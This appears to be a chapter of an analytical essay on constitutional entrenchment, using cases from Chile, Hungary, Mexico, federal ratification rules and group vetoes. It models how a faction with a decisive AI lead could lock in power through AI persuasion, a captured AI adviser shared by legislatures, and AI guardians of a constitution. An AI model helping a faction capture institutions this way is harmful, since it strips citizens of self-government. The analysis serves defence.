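Fidesz gave a bonus to the party in first place because it expected to stay there. Pinochet's government gave one to the party in second place, after the 1988 vote had shown that the government's supporters would probably come second. A faction that knows its AI lead will be short has good reason to favor second place too.

In 2005 Lagos, by then president, signed the reform that abolished the appointed senators. The right agreed partly because it no longer benefited from the seats. After 15 years in office, the centre-left had gained influence over who filled them, and one of its former presidents had a seat for life. The electoral system lasted until 2015, 25 years after Pinochet left the presidency.

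In 2020, 78 per cent of Chilean voters chose to replace the constitution. An elected convention had to approve each article by two-thirds, and the right had 37 of its 155 seats, too few to block anything. In September 2022 voters rejected the draft by 62 per cent to 38. The right then won two-thirds of the seats on a second drafting body, which needed only three-fifths to approve an article. In December 2023 voters rejected that draft too, by 56 per cent to 44. Both times, a supermajority of drafters could ignore the other side and produced a text that most voters didn't want.

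The old constitution survived because the people who disliked it couldn't agree on a replacement. A high threshold didn't save it, since each draft needed only a simple majority in the referendum. Amendments had also removed many of its worst features, and in 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for further amendments to four-sevenths. A faction defending its own constitution may not have to make it popular if it can use AI to keep opponents divided over the alternative.

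### Seats that no election can take away

Unlike Chile's right, which still had to win about a third of the vote, Myanmar's army can block constitutional amendments without winning any. Under the constitution that its generals introduced in 2008, the commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of parliament, or 166 of 664 members. An amendment needs the votes of more than 75 per cent of all members, so it would fall one vote short even if all 498 elected members supported it.

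In 2020 the governing party, the National League for Democracy, proposed reducing the army's share of seats in stages, and the army's members blocked the change. The League won another landslide that November, and in February 2021 the army seized power. The army's veto had protected its seats, but evidently that was not enough for the generals, who could still use force.

A faction with a short-lived AI lead might gain most from an amendment that reserved it enough seats to block all later amendments. Its privileges would then be safe from a lawful vote even if it lost every election and its rivals built equally good AI.

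### How Fidesz locked Hungary's constitution

When Fidesz won its first two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. That meant 309 of 386 members, and Fidesz and its ally had 263. But two-thirds of parliament could repeal the four-fifths rule, and Fidesz did so within months.

Hungary's parliament passed the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the bill. No opposition member voted for it, and there was no referendum. The constitution required a two-thirds vote to change laws on subjects such as elections, the courts, and parts of the tax and pension systems. An ordinary majority that replaced Fidesz could not have changed these laws.

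Fidesz also appointed people to important posts for much longer than parliament's four-year term. The chief prosecutor served for nine years and constitutional judges for twelve. A three-member Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and if parliament hadn't passed one by the end of March, the president could dissolve parliament. People chosen under Fidesz could therefore have forced a new government into an early election.

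All of this depended on no other party winning two-thirds of the seats. Tisza won 141 seats in April 2026, enough to change the president, judges and two-thirds laws that Fidesz had put in place. If it had won nine fewer, it would have had to govern with them.

### What Tisza did with the same power

Tisza's first constitutional amendment, in June 2026, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past service, and OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that this effectively stops the Fidesz leader Viktor Orbán from returning to the job.

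The government published a much larger amendment, the 17th, on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its ally absent, according to the Romanian news channel Digi24. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen in 2024. It set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which pushed out the head of their court, and barred anyone who has already spent 12 years in parliament from standing for election. It also repealed the Fiscal Council's veto and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote.

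Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that Tisza had a mandate to repair the damage Fidesz had done, but criticises the haste and lack of due process. The constitution already had an impeachment procedure, which the government chose not to use. Human Rights Watch compares the new age limit to Fidesz's own tactic in 2011, when it lowered the retirement age for all judges to 62 to get rid of senior ones. IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* reports that a politician from Fidesz's ally, the KDNP, complained that any president could now lose office "with a single sentence".

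The government argues in its defence, according to OSW's summary, that Fidesz had arranged the constitution to prevent real political change even after losing office. Impeachment would have gone before the Constitutional Court, whose members Fidesz had largely chosen. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) calls Sulyok's removal justified as an exceptional and temporary step, because his apparent partiality had destroyed his credibility in a post that should stand above party politics.

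Fidesz had used the same tactic against András Baka, removing him as head of the Supreme Court in 2011. The European Court of Human Rights later found that this violated his rights. Even so, he considered Tisza's approach justified if it led to a new constitutional order. AP (2026) reported that parliament elected him in August to replace Sulyok, by 140 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote.

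Some of Tisza's changes will help whoever governs next. If Fidesz wins a simple majority at the next election, it too will be able to pass a budget without the Fiscal Council and change more laws without a two-thirds vote. But other changes add restrictions that only another two-thirds majority could lift. One is the 12-year limit, which according to The Insider's *Венгерский парламент принял поправку к Конституции, которая обяжет президента уйти в отставку* falls mainly on Fidesz and its ally, many of whose members have sat in parliament for decades.

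In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek similarly find some changes necessary and others possibly counterproductive. The public also had only five days to comment, which the case for removing Fidesz's appointees doesn't explain. In *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, calls removing certain officials critically important but asks for more time. It argues that following the procedure properly would take away an excuse for those officials to resist.

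A two-thirds rule gave both governments the same power to change the constitution. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza's share of votes and seats nearly mirrors Fidesz's in 2022, and describes Tisza as turning Fidesz's weapons against it. Tisza's voters had not clearly asked for a new constitution, since the party's leader, Péter Magyar, first raised the possibility at the last rally of the campaign, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*.

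Magyar's government began work on a new constitution on 2 December. Infostart's *Bejelentés* (2026) reports that he expects it to take at least a year. A Fidesz rule may obstruct the referendum he has promised. Under the Fundamental Law, a referendum is valid only if half of all eligible voters, just over 4 million people, cast a valid vote. Tisza got 3.3 million votes in April. *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper critical of the government, warns that an opposition boycott could therefore block the new constitution. Tisza could first use its two-thirds majority to change the turnout rule, but that would hardly convince Fidesz's voters that the new constitution was theirs too.

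Outside scrutiny came too late to affect Sulyok's removal. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, was due to consider the removal on 11 and 12 December (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*), nearly five months after he lost office.

### When does a rule survive a vote on itself?

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting rules would survive a vote, held under the rule itself, on whether to keep it. They called such rules self-stable. The people in their model don't know what proposals will come up, but they have some idea how often they will want change. Each person prefers whichever rule is more likely to give them their way.

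Suppose five people need four votes to decide anything, including a change to this rule, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal. Each will get their way 62.5 per cent of the time. If three votes were enough, each would get their way about 69 per cent of the time, so all five would vote to lower the threshold. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) summarises Barberà and Jackson's result that simple majority is the only stable rule when a single rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to itself.

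The five people in the example have the same expectations, but a faction with privileges to protect expects to oppose reform far more often than everyone else. In a chamber of 100 with a two-thirds rule, 34 members who expect to oppose every reform will also oppose lowering the threshold, and they have enough votes to stop it. If the faction has only 33 members, the other 67 can lower the threshold to a simple majority and then repeal the faction's privileges one at a time, even if some of the 67 drop out.

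The model can also include a separate, stricter rule for amendments. Gafni finds that simple majority rule among an odd number of voters is secure if changing it requires unanimity and indifferent voters vote to keep it. Majority rule satisfies as many voters as possible on every decision, so no other rule can make all of them better off.

A high threshold for ordinary laws is less secure. Suppose 99 people in three equal groups need 75 votes to pass anything, and they expect three proposals, each supported by a different pair of groups. Every proposal gets 66 votes and fails, so each person gets their way once, on the proposal they opposed. Under simple majority rule, all three would pass and each person would get their way twice. All 99 would therefore vote to switch to majority rule, even if the change required unanimity. A faction that requires a two-thirds vote for too much of everyday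 government may give its own supporters a reason to repeal that requirement.

Gafni also considers rules that give some people more power than others. If voters are equally likely to be on either side of any question, and indifferent voters might vote either way, dictatorship is the only rule sure to survive a vote on itself. (This result covers rules under which unanimous votes always prevail and extra support never hurts a proposal.) A dictator always gets their way, so they never have a reason to vote for change. Under any other rule, some group with enough votes to change it might do so.

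The result depends heavily on the assumption about indifferent voters, who may well vote against a change that gains them nothing. More rules also survive if voters think ahead. In computer searches with four and five voters, Gafni found additional stable rules that served the voters better overall. The voters refused a change that would have helped them at first because they could see it would lead to something worse.

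None of this protects an amendment rule from a government that works around it. Gafni doubts that a separate, stricter rule for amendments offers much security, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make it meaningless.

### Could AI make the lock permanent?

Chile's appointed senators served fixed terms, and the people who replaced them owed less to Pinochet. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could prevent this kind of drift. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. AI systems could carry out those goals without ageing or retiring. If a new situation made the goals unclear, the institution could restart an early version of the AI and ask how it would have interpreted them. Copies of the AI could check one another for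 changes. If such an institution could defend itself against every outside threat, it might last for millions of years.

A faction could use the same methods to guard its constitution. Human judges may gradually reinterpret a text, and soldiers may stop wanting to defend it. AI that still understood the text as the faction did on the day it won the vote would not reinterpret it or stop defending it.

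Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument assumes a dominant institution whose military and economic power nobody can contest. No such institution has ever existed. They therefore think lock-in depends mainly on whether one could emerge, which is more a matter of politics than of technology. Democracies have elections, separated powers and individual rights to prevent one from emerging. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might agree to share power permanently, with AI enforcing the deal. Goldstein and Salib don't see why the groups would want such a deal when they can already use contracts, legislation and elections.

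Their reply is a good reason to doubt that capable AI alone would lead to permanent lock-in. It is less reassuring about a faction with a decisive AI advantage, which by definition its rivals could not match even together. The faction would also need much less than Finnveden and colleagues describe, because dominating one country for 50 years would deprive most of that country's adults of any later chance to change the constitution. And the faction might have rewritten the protections that Goldstein and Salib rely on.

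If rivals caught up within a year or two, the faction's AI guardians would face opponents with their own AI. The faction might then have to rely on its blocking minority, as Chile's right did, and hope that nobody won enough seats to overcome it. Its opponents might not wait to win that many seats. Goldstein and Salib note that people accept losing an election because they expect a chance to win later ones. If a faction's amendments make later victories useless, its opponents have less reason to keep to the constitution.

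## Does it help to require the consent of many separate bodies?

A party that wins two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament can rewrite the constitution without anyone else's consent. In a federation, a party may also need the consent of states or provinces, which have their own legislatures. A faction should find it much harder to capture dozens of legislatures than to capture one.

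Requiring the consent of many legislatures helps if each one decides independently. If the same party runs most of them, or they all rely on the same source of advice, a faction that wins over one may win over the rest with little extra effort.

### Fifty states and ten provinces

American states count equally in ratification, whatever their population. An amendment takes effect as soon as 38 of the 50 have ratified it, according to the National Archives. Members of Congress have introduced about 12,000 amendments since 1789, according to Richard Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022). Congress has sent only 33 to the states, which have ratified 27. Nearly all the failures therefore happened in Congress, although its members may have dropped some proposals because they expected the states to refuse.

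Congress also decides whether state legislatures or specially elected conventions will vote on an amendment. It has chosen conventions only once, for the repeal of Prohibition in 1933. A faction that controlled Congress could choose whichever it expected to ratify the amendment.

Canada has five procedures for amending its constitution, which apply to different subjects. The general procedure requires the consent of the House of Commons, the Senate and the legislatures of at least seven of the ten provinces, together having at least half the population of all ten. Some changes need every province to agree. The Government of Canada's *The Canadian Constitution* gives the composition of the Supreme Court as an example, and changes to the amendment procedures themselves also need unanimous provincial agreement.

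Canada has used the general procedure successfully once, in 1983, to add to the constitution's section on Aboriginal rights, and has never succeeded with the unanimity procedure. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Amending Formula* (2019) describes two failed attempts at wider reform. Two provinces had not ratified the Meech Lake Accord by its 1990 deadline, and voters rejected the Charlottetown Accord in 1992. But Albert counts eleven amendments between 1982 and 2015 in *The Difficulty of Constitutional Amendment in Canada*, and ten of them used easier procedures. These let Parliament or a province act alone on some matters, and let Parliament act with only the affected provinces on others.

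On top of the constitution's own requirements, a 1996 Canadian federal law requires many amendments to have the consent of Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, two Atlantic provinces and two Prairie provinces before Parliament can consider them. This is an ordinary law, so a faction with a simple majority in Parliament could repeal it before proposing its amendment.

### Why separate decisions are hard to win

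Suppose each American state has the same chance, p, of ratifying an amendment, and no state's decision affects another's. The chance that exactly k states ratify is:

C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k states from 50. Summing over k from 38 to 50 gives the chance that the amendment passes. The table shows the same calculation for Canada, leaving out the population requirement, and for Mexico, where 17 of 32 state legislatures (counting Mexico City's) must agree.

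| Rule | Each body has a 50% chance of agreeing | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 38 of 50 | 0.015% | 22% | 81% |
| Canada, general procedure: 7 of 10 | 17% | 65% | 88% |
| Canada, unanimity: 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 11% |
| Mexico: 17 of 32 | 43% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If each state or province has a 50 per cent chance of consenting, the American rule is even harder to satisfy than Canadian unanimity, but at 80 per cent it is much easier. With so many states, the number that ratify will usually be close to the average, so an amendment almost always fails when the average is far below the required 38 and usually passes when it is above 38. Under unanimity, a single province can block an amendment even when each one is likely to consent.

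A faction therefore doesn't have to control any state completely. If its money and persuasion raise every state's chance of agreeing from 50 to 80 per cent, the amendment's chance of passing rises from about 1 in 6,500 to more than 4 in 5.

The number of states matters as well as the fraction that must agree. Albert cites an estimate by the law professor Rosalind Dixon that the original requirement of ten states out of thirteen was about as demanding as 31 out of 50 would be today. The probabilities are similar if each state has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing: at least ten of thirteen would agree 4.6 per cent of the time, and at least 31 of 50 about 6 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the states decide separately. Adding 37 states that always copied the first thirteen would provide no extra protection.

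The faction may also get several attempts. An American state that refuses an amendment can vote on it again later, and Congress usually allows seven years for ratification. If each state had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing each year, regardless of its earlier votes, it would have a 79 per cent chance of agreeing within seven years. An amendment with almost no chance of ratification in any single year would then have about a 76 per cent chance over the whole period. States have sometimes tried to withdraw their ratifications, but whether they can is disputed. Canadian provinces can withdraw their consent until an amendment is final, as Newfoundland did with the Meech Lake Accord.

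### When the states move together

Now suppose the national mood is equally likely to be favourable or hostile to an amendment. Each state has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying in a favourable mood and a 20 per cent chance in a hostile one. Each state's overall chance of ratifying is still 50 per cent, but the amendment passes about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.015 per cent when the states decide independently.

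The next table shows what happens if states always vote in groups, perhaps because one party or donor controls each group. Every group has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing.

| How the 50 states decide | Chance that at least 38 ratify |
|---|---|
| Separately | 0.015% |
| In 25 pairs | 0.7% |
| In 10 groups of five | 5.5% |
| In 5 groups of ten | 19% |
| All together | 50% |

American states tend to move together. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats gained seats in nearly every state that elected legislators, according to NHPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026). Before the election, Republicans controlled 28 state legislatures and Democrats 18. With some votes still uncounted, Democrats seemed likely to control 24 and Republicans 22.

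That was a historic change, but it left the Democrats 14 states short of the 38 they would need to ratify an amendment alone. The Republicans could still easily block one, since that takes only 13 states. America's protection currently comes more from lasting disagreement between the states than from the need for 50 independent decisions. If 25 states each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and the other 25 each had a 5 per cent chance, the average would still be 50 per cent, but the amendment would have less than one chance in a billion of passing. A faction would need more than a good election year, because it would have to win over states that strongly oppose it.

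### Mexico's judicial reform of 2024

Mexico also had a federal ratification rule, but in 2024 its governing coalition secured ratification of a judicial amendment in about a day. The amendment replaced appointed federal judges with elected ones and reduced the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who had often clashed with the courts, proposed it in February. Claudia Sheinbaum, his party's candidate to succeed him, promised to pass it if voters gave the coalition a supermajority.

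In June, the coalition of López Obrador's party, Morena, and two smaller parties won about 55 per cent of the vote for the lower house and 364 of its 500 seats, or 73 per cent. It won 83 of the 128 Senate seats, or 65 per cent, which was three short of the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority with every senator present. In August, two senators from a small opposition party joined the coalition, which left it needing one more vote.

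Mexico's lower house approved the judicial reform on 4 September by 359 votes to 135, and then by 357 to 130 after considering changes to the text. In the Senate, the leaders of the three opposition parties said all their members would vote against it. On 10 September, Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez, an opposition senator, took leave, and his father, his substitute, took his seat. Protesters then broke into the Senate and forced it to move to another building, where Yunes Márquez returned and said he would support the reform. It passed by 86 votes to 41 at about 4 a.m. the next day, ABC News reported in *Mexico's Senate approves contentious judicial overhaul after protesters storm chamber*.

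The coalition would have had enough votes even if Yunes Márquez had opposed the reform, though Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves AMLO's judicial reform to overhaul Mexico's judiciary* calls his the defining vote. Mexico requires two-thirds of the members present, and another opposition senator, Daniel Barreda, was absent, dealing with his father's arrest in the state of Campeche. His absence reduced the number needed from 86 to 85, which helped the coalition as much as a defection would have. Opposition senators called the arrest a kidnapping, and their parties also alleged bribery attempts and threats.

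The states might have provided a separate check. Oaxaca's legislature ratified the reform within hours, 42 to 0. By Thursday morning, little more than a day after the Senate vote, 17 legislatures had ratified it, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). López Obrador, shown with the list in a photograph published by Mexico News Daily, told reporters the number was already 18. By 13 September, 23 had ratified and only Querétaro and Jalisco had refused.

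Most of the legislatures used fast-track procedures, and few of them can have examined the reform closely in a day. The governing party was already strong enough in the states to expect success. This doesn't prove that the states copied one another, since the 32 legislatures could each have had their own reasons to support the reform. A stricter rule might not have helped much, because three-quarters of 32 is 24, just one more than had ratified by 13 September.

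The Supreme Court came closer to stopping part of the reform. Opposition parties challenged it, and Justice Juan Luis González Alcántara Carrancá drafted a ruling that would have struck down the election of lower federal judges but let voters choose Supreme Court justices. On 5 November, seven of the eleven justices supported his draft, one short of the eight votes required. A minority of four was therefore enough to save a reform that had itself needed a supermajority. Congress's leaders and Sheinbaum, by then president, had already said they would disregard such a ruling, on the grounds that the court had no power to review constitutional amendments.

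The coalition did all this without an AI advantage. It also had a reasonable claim to public support, because it had campaigned on the reform and three polls in June 2024 found about 80 per cent in favour. But only about half of those polled had heard of the proposal before, and one of the polls was Morena's own. When Mexico held its first judicial elections in June 2025, 13 per cent of voters took part. Low turnout can have many causes, but it is another reason to doubt that the earlier support was strong.

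### What would make the bodies independent?

Ratifying bodies are more independent of each other if their voters have different concerns. A faction finds it harder to please both a farming province and an industrial one than two provinces with similar voters and concerns. Canada's regional consent law tries to use these differences by requiring an amendment to have support in the east, the centre and the west. But different regions can still follow the same national party.

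Separate election dates help if the faction's popularity is brief. Mexico, by contrast, chose its president, all its deputies and all its senators on the same day in 2024. Suppose AI persuasion gives a faction a surge of support that lasts one year. If all 50 states elect legislators that year, the surge can influence every election. If they spread their elections evenly over four years, it can influence only 12 or 13. But a faction that keeps its AI lead for four years can influence them all.

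The same donors can influence legislatures that vote on different days. Both American parties have national committees that coordinate state campaigns, and the Republican one blamed its 2026 losses partly on heavy spending for Democrats, NHPR reports. A wealthy faction could use such a committee to support candidates in dozens of states at once. Limits on donations from outside a state would make this harder, though they would also stop outsiders from helping candidates who oppose the faction. Public funding for state campaigns would give opponents some money without that drawback.

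Voters in different states also need separate sources of information. A local newspaper can tell readers how an amendment would affect their state and ask the state's representatives about it. If people in every state ask the same chatbot, whoever controls it can influence all 50 electorates.

### Fifty legislatures and one AI adviser

Legislators could be even more exposed than voters to a common AI supplier. They and their staff may ask an AI system to summarise an amendment, find its legal effects or recommend how to vote. If the legislatures share a system that a faction controls, having 50 of them may add little protection.

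Suppose each legislature follows the AI's recommendation 60 per cent of the time and otherwise decides for itself, with a 50 per cent chance of voting yes. If the faction makes the AI recommend yes, each legislature's chance of voting yes rises to 80 per cent, and the amendment has an 81 per cent chance of passing. If legislatures follow the AI only 40 per cent of the time, the amendment still has a 22 per cent chance of passing.

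Now suppose five suppliers each advise ten states, and the faction controls only one supplier. Each of that supplier's ten states still has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, but each of the other 40 has a 50 per cent chance. The amendment's chance of ratification falls from 81 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

Those figures assume that the other suppliers are independent, which would need checking. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Legislatures could first test the systems on draft amendments that contain known flaws. If all five overlook the same clause, the extra systems add little protection.

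Relying on a single supplier can cause problems even if the supplier is honest. If its AI fails to flag a clause that would let the president postpone elections, legislators in all 50 states may miss it. If the states used separate advisers, at least one state would be more likely to notice the problem and warn the others. The states could share their evidence and still decide separately.

A decisive AI advantage makes this remedy harder to use, because legislatures that refused the faction's system to stay independent might have to accept worse advice. The faction would probably also tell them that refusing was foolish. A weaker AI could still check many specific claims, and human lawyers could look into any disagreement. But the weaker AI might miss a flaw that a much stronger system had hidden in the text.

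### The cost of too many vetoes

Requiring consent from a larger number of independent bodies can also block changes that a country badly needs. Albert calls the American constitution "constructively unamendable", meaning that amendment is legal but political conditions make it impossible in practice. He points out that 15 of its 27 amendments came in the first third of its history, seven in the second and only five in the last. The most recent took effect in 1992, but Congress had proposed it in 1789.

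Making a constitution hard to amend could help it resist a faction with powerful AI, but it could also help the faction block new limits on AI. In the United States, the faction could block an amendment by keeping 13 states on its side, and the 13 least populous states have less than 5 per cent of the population. It would need to control only one chamber of the legislature in each state, except Nebraska, which has a single chamber.

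The difficulty of amendment also depends on who wants the change. Albert argues that party divisions make amendment harder, and that it is easier when one party dominates enough legislatures to amend the constitution without opposition support. A rule requiring many consents could therefore block a moderate reform with supporters in both parties, yet let through a partisan one if a single party controlled nearly all the states. Mexico's reform shows how quickly a dominant party can pass such an amendment.

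Formal rules only partly explain how often constitutions change. Americans ratified four amendments between 1913 and 1920 under the same rule they have today, and some observers worried that amendment had become too easy. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicted constitutional change better than its amendment rule did. The threshold therefore looks less reliable as a defence, because a faction that persuaded people to see frequent amendments as normal might make change easier without touching the rule.

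When formal amendment is too hard, people look for other ways to change the constitution. Albert notes that American judges now do much of this by interpreting the old text in new ways. A faction that couldn't win 38 states might instead try to fill the Supreme Court with sympathetic judges, whom a simple majority of the Senate can confirm. Requiring more bodies to ratify amendments wouldn't prevent this.

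Albert is drawn to Thomas Jefferson's proposal that each generation get a chance to revise its constitution, every 19 or 20 years. This would keep old rules from lasting merely because nobody could assemble enough votes to repeal them. But a faction would know the date years in advance and could prepare for it. If the revision fell while the faction had a large AI lead, the faction could do a great deal of harm at once.

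Canada's approach seems safer because the consent required depends on the change. Newfoundland could add Labrador to its official name without the consent of all the other provinces, but changing the composition of the Supreme Court requires every province to agree. In Mexico, a majority of state legislatures was enough to ratify changes to the Supreme Court. A constitution could, like Canada's, reserve its strictest procedure for changes to courts, elections and the amendment rules, which a faction would have most reason to change. Someone would still have to decide which procedure each amendment needed, and a faction that controlled that decision could send its proposals through the easiest one.

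## Can a minority's veto stop an amendment that most people support?

Quebec can refuse a Canadian amendment because French-speakers are a majority there and control its legislature. A minority scattered across a country has no legislature of its own, so it gains nothing from a rule that counts provinces. A concurrent majority protects such a minority more directly, by requiring each of several groups to consent separately. An amendment with 85 per cent support can still fail if one protected group opposes it.

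### From Calhoun to Lijphart

The American politician John C. Calhoun made the best-known early case for a minority veto in A Disquisition on Government, published in 1851, a year after his death. He argued that a simple majority will tax and govern everyone else for its own benefit, and that written limits won't stop it because the majority also interprets them. He proposed giving each major interest a share in making the laws or a veto over them. He expected this to lead to compromise rather than deadlock, since juries that have to be unanimous usually agree.

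The interest Calhoun had in mind was the slaveholding South. He had called slavery "a positive good", and he suggested that the United States have two presidents, one from each section of the country, each with the power to veto laws. About 58 per cent of the people in his state, South Carolina, were slaves in 1850, and his scheme gave them no veto. He did not explain in his argument why slaveholders should count as an interest and the people they enslaved should not. Any system of group vetoes has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which groups get a veto.

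In the twentieth century, the political scientist Arend Lijphart made the veto one part of a broader system for countries divided by religion, language or ethnicity. Under this system, the groups also govern together, receive seats and public jobs in proportion to their size, and run some of their own affairs. According to McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, Lijphart thought groups would seldom use their vetoes because other groups could retaliate, everyone could see the danger of deadlock, and a group that knew it could block a threat would feel safe enough not to block everything else.

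### How often do groups use their vetoes?

Belgium requires concurrent majorities for "special laws", which settle matters such as the powers of its regions. In each chamber, a special law needs a majority of the Dutch-speaking members, a majority of the French-speaking members and two-thirds of all votes cast. The French-speaking group has about 60 of the 150 seats in the main chamber, so about 30 people can stop a law that the other 120 support. An amendment to the constitution itself, however, needs two-thirds of the votes but no separate majorities.

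Belgian parties usually negotiate an agreement before they hold a vote, so it is hard to say how many special laws the rule has blocked. But the rule does cause delay. After the 2010 election, the parties took 541 days to form a government, largely because they couldn't agree on reforming the state. Belgium also has an "alarm bell", which lets three-quarters of a language group suspend an ordinary bill and send it to the cabinet. According to McCulloch, the groups have used it only twice.

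Northern Ireland's vetoes have been used much more often. Its Assembly is divided mainly between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Any 30 members can present a "petition of concern" against a proposal. The proposal then needs a majority of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of all votes, including at least 40 per cent of each side's votes.

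McCulloch counts seven petitions between 1998 and 2003, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 118 between 2011 and 2016. Of those 118, 46 were against separate amendments to one welfare bill, so the total overstates the number of disputes. Only the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had enough members to petition without help, and it did so 82 times in those five years, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and a DUP petition blocked it. Petitions also blocked the punishment of three members whom an investigator had found guilty of misconduct.

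The DUP later lost seats, and a 2022 law requires petitioners to come from at least two parties and wait 14 days before confirming a petition. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* reports that no petition succeeded for ten years, until unionists blocked a motion about observer status in the European Parliament in January 2026. That November, 43 of 73 members voted for a bill to support Irish-language schools, but another petition blocked it (Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*).

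Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs each have five seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of Bosnia and Herzegovina's parliament. Three of a group's five delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy one of the group's vital interests. The proposal then needs a majority in all three delegations. If another group disputes the claim, a committee has five days to find a compromise before the case goes to the Constitutional Court. Between 1996 and 2013 the court ruled on nine such claims and upheld four. McCulloch suggests that having to justify the veto may be one reason groups use it sparingly.

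The Bosnian figures don't show how many proposals politicians abandoned because they expected a veto. The most ambitious attempt to amend the constitution, a package of amendments in April 2006, failed because of the two-thirds requirement rather than this veto. It got 26 of 42 votes in the lower chamber, two short.

### Why persuading the majority isn't enough

Suppose a minority makes up 20 of every 100 voters, and a faction proposes an amendment to close the minority's schools. At first, 53 of the 80 majority voters and 2 of the 20 minority voters support it, or 55 per cent of all voters. The faction's AI then wins over another 13 per cent of each group, which is a generous estimate of its influence. Support rises to 68 per cent, which meets a two-thirds threshold.

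Under a concurrent majority, the amendment still fails badly, because only 23 per cent of the minority supports it. A three-quarters threshold would stop it too, but the faction could meet that threshold by persuading more of the majority. A concurrent majority would still require 11 of the 20 minority voters, even if the faction won over all 80 in the majority.

The faction could instead aim its whole campaign at the minority. It would have to convert another nine of every hundred voters, fewer than the 12 it originally needed to reach two-thirds. Minority voters should be harder to convert, since they would lose their schools, but in the British chatbot experiments the estimated shifts were larger among people who started out opposed. The veto is safer if the minority also has newspapers, teachers and community organisations that the faction doesn't control.

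A group veto gives much weaker protection when the amendment affects everybody alike. If the faction wants to abolish presidential term limits, minority voters may find its arguments as convincing as everyone else does. The faction can also offer them something in return. A minority that has wanted its own university for decades might accept the end of term limits to get one. The group's consent would be genuine, but other citizens would have lost a protection that the group had no particular reason to defend.

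### The price of 11 votes

Suppose a chamber of 100 includes 20 members from the minority. An amendment needs two-thirds of the whole chamber and a majority of those 20. The faction starts with 70 votes, none from the minority. Each opponent would change sides for $1 million, and nobody is bidding against the faction.

The last column of the table gives the price of blocking a reform when the faction has five votes and the other 95 members, including all 20 from the minority, support the reform.

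| Rule | Cost of passing the faction's amendment | Cost of blocking the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the chamber | Nothing | $29 million |
| Three-quarters of the chamber | $5 million | $21 million |
| Two-thirds, with a majority of the minority's members | $11 million | $10 million |

The group veto makes the faction's amendment the hardest to pass and the reform the easiest to block. To block the reform under a plain two-thirds rule, the faction must control just over a third of the chamber. With the group veto it needs only ten people, and in Bosnia's House of Peoples three can start the veto procedure.

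The veto also raises the price of passing an amendment when a rival is bidding for votes against it. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, buying a two-thirds majority in a 100-member chamber costs 2.9W, where W is the rival's budget. If the minority can also block the amendment, the rival needs to win back only ten of the minority's 20 members, so the faction has to pay each of the 20 W/10, or 2W in total. It pays the other 80 members W/34 each, or about 2.4W. The faction therefore pays about 4.4W altogether, roughly what a 78 per cent threshold would cost.

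These calculations assume that the 20 members decide separately. If they all belong to one party and its leader chooses who can stand at the next election, the faction may only have to win over the leader. It might offer a ministry or find something embarrassing in the leader's past. If the leader refuses, the faction can support a rival for the leadership. A small group's leadership election has few voters, so a campaign that would have little effect on a national election could decide it.

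### Who speaks for the group?

A faction may find it easier to start a new party for the group than to capture the old one. In 1990 the Tigrayan-led rebels who were about to take power in Ethiopia set up a party for the Oromo, the country's largest ethnic group, and recruited some of its members from prisoners of war. The party ran the Oromo region for more than two decades while the Tigrayan leadership dominated the national government. After years of protests by young Oromo, it turned against its sponsors, and one of its politicians, Abiy Ahmed, became prime minister in 2018. A party like this can stop obeying its sponsor once it has offices and supporters of its own, but AI could help the sponsor notice the first signs of independence and replace the people responsible.

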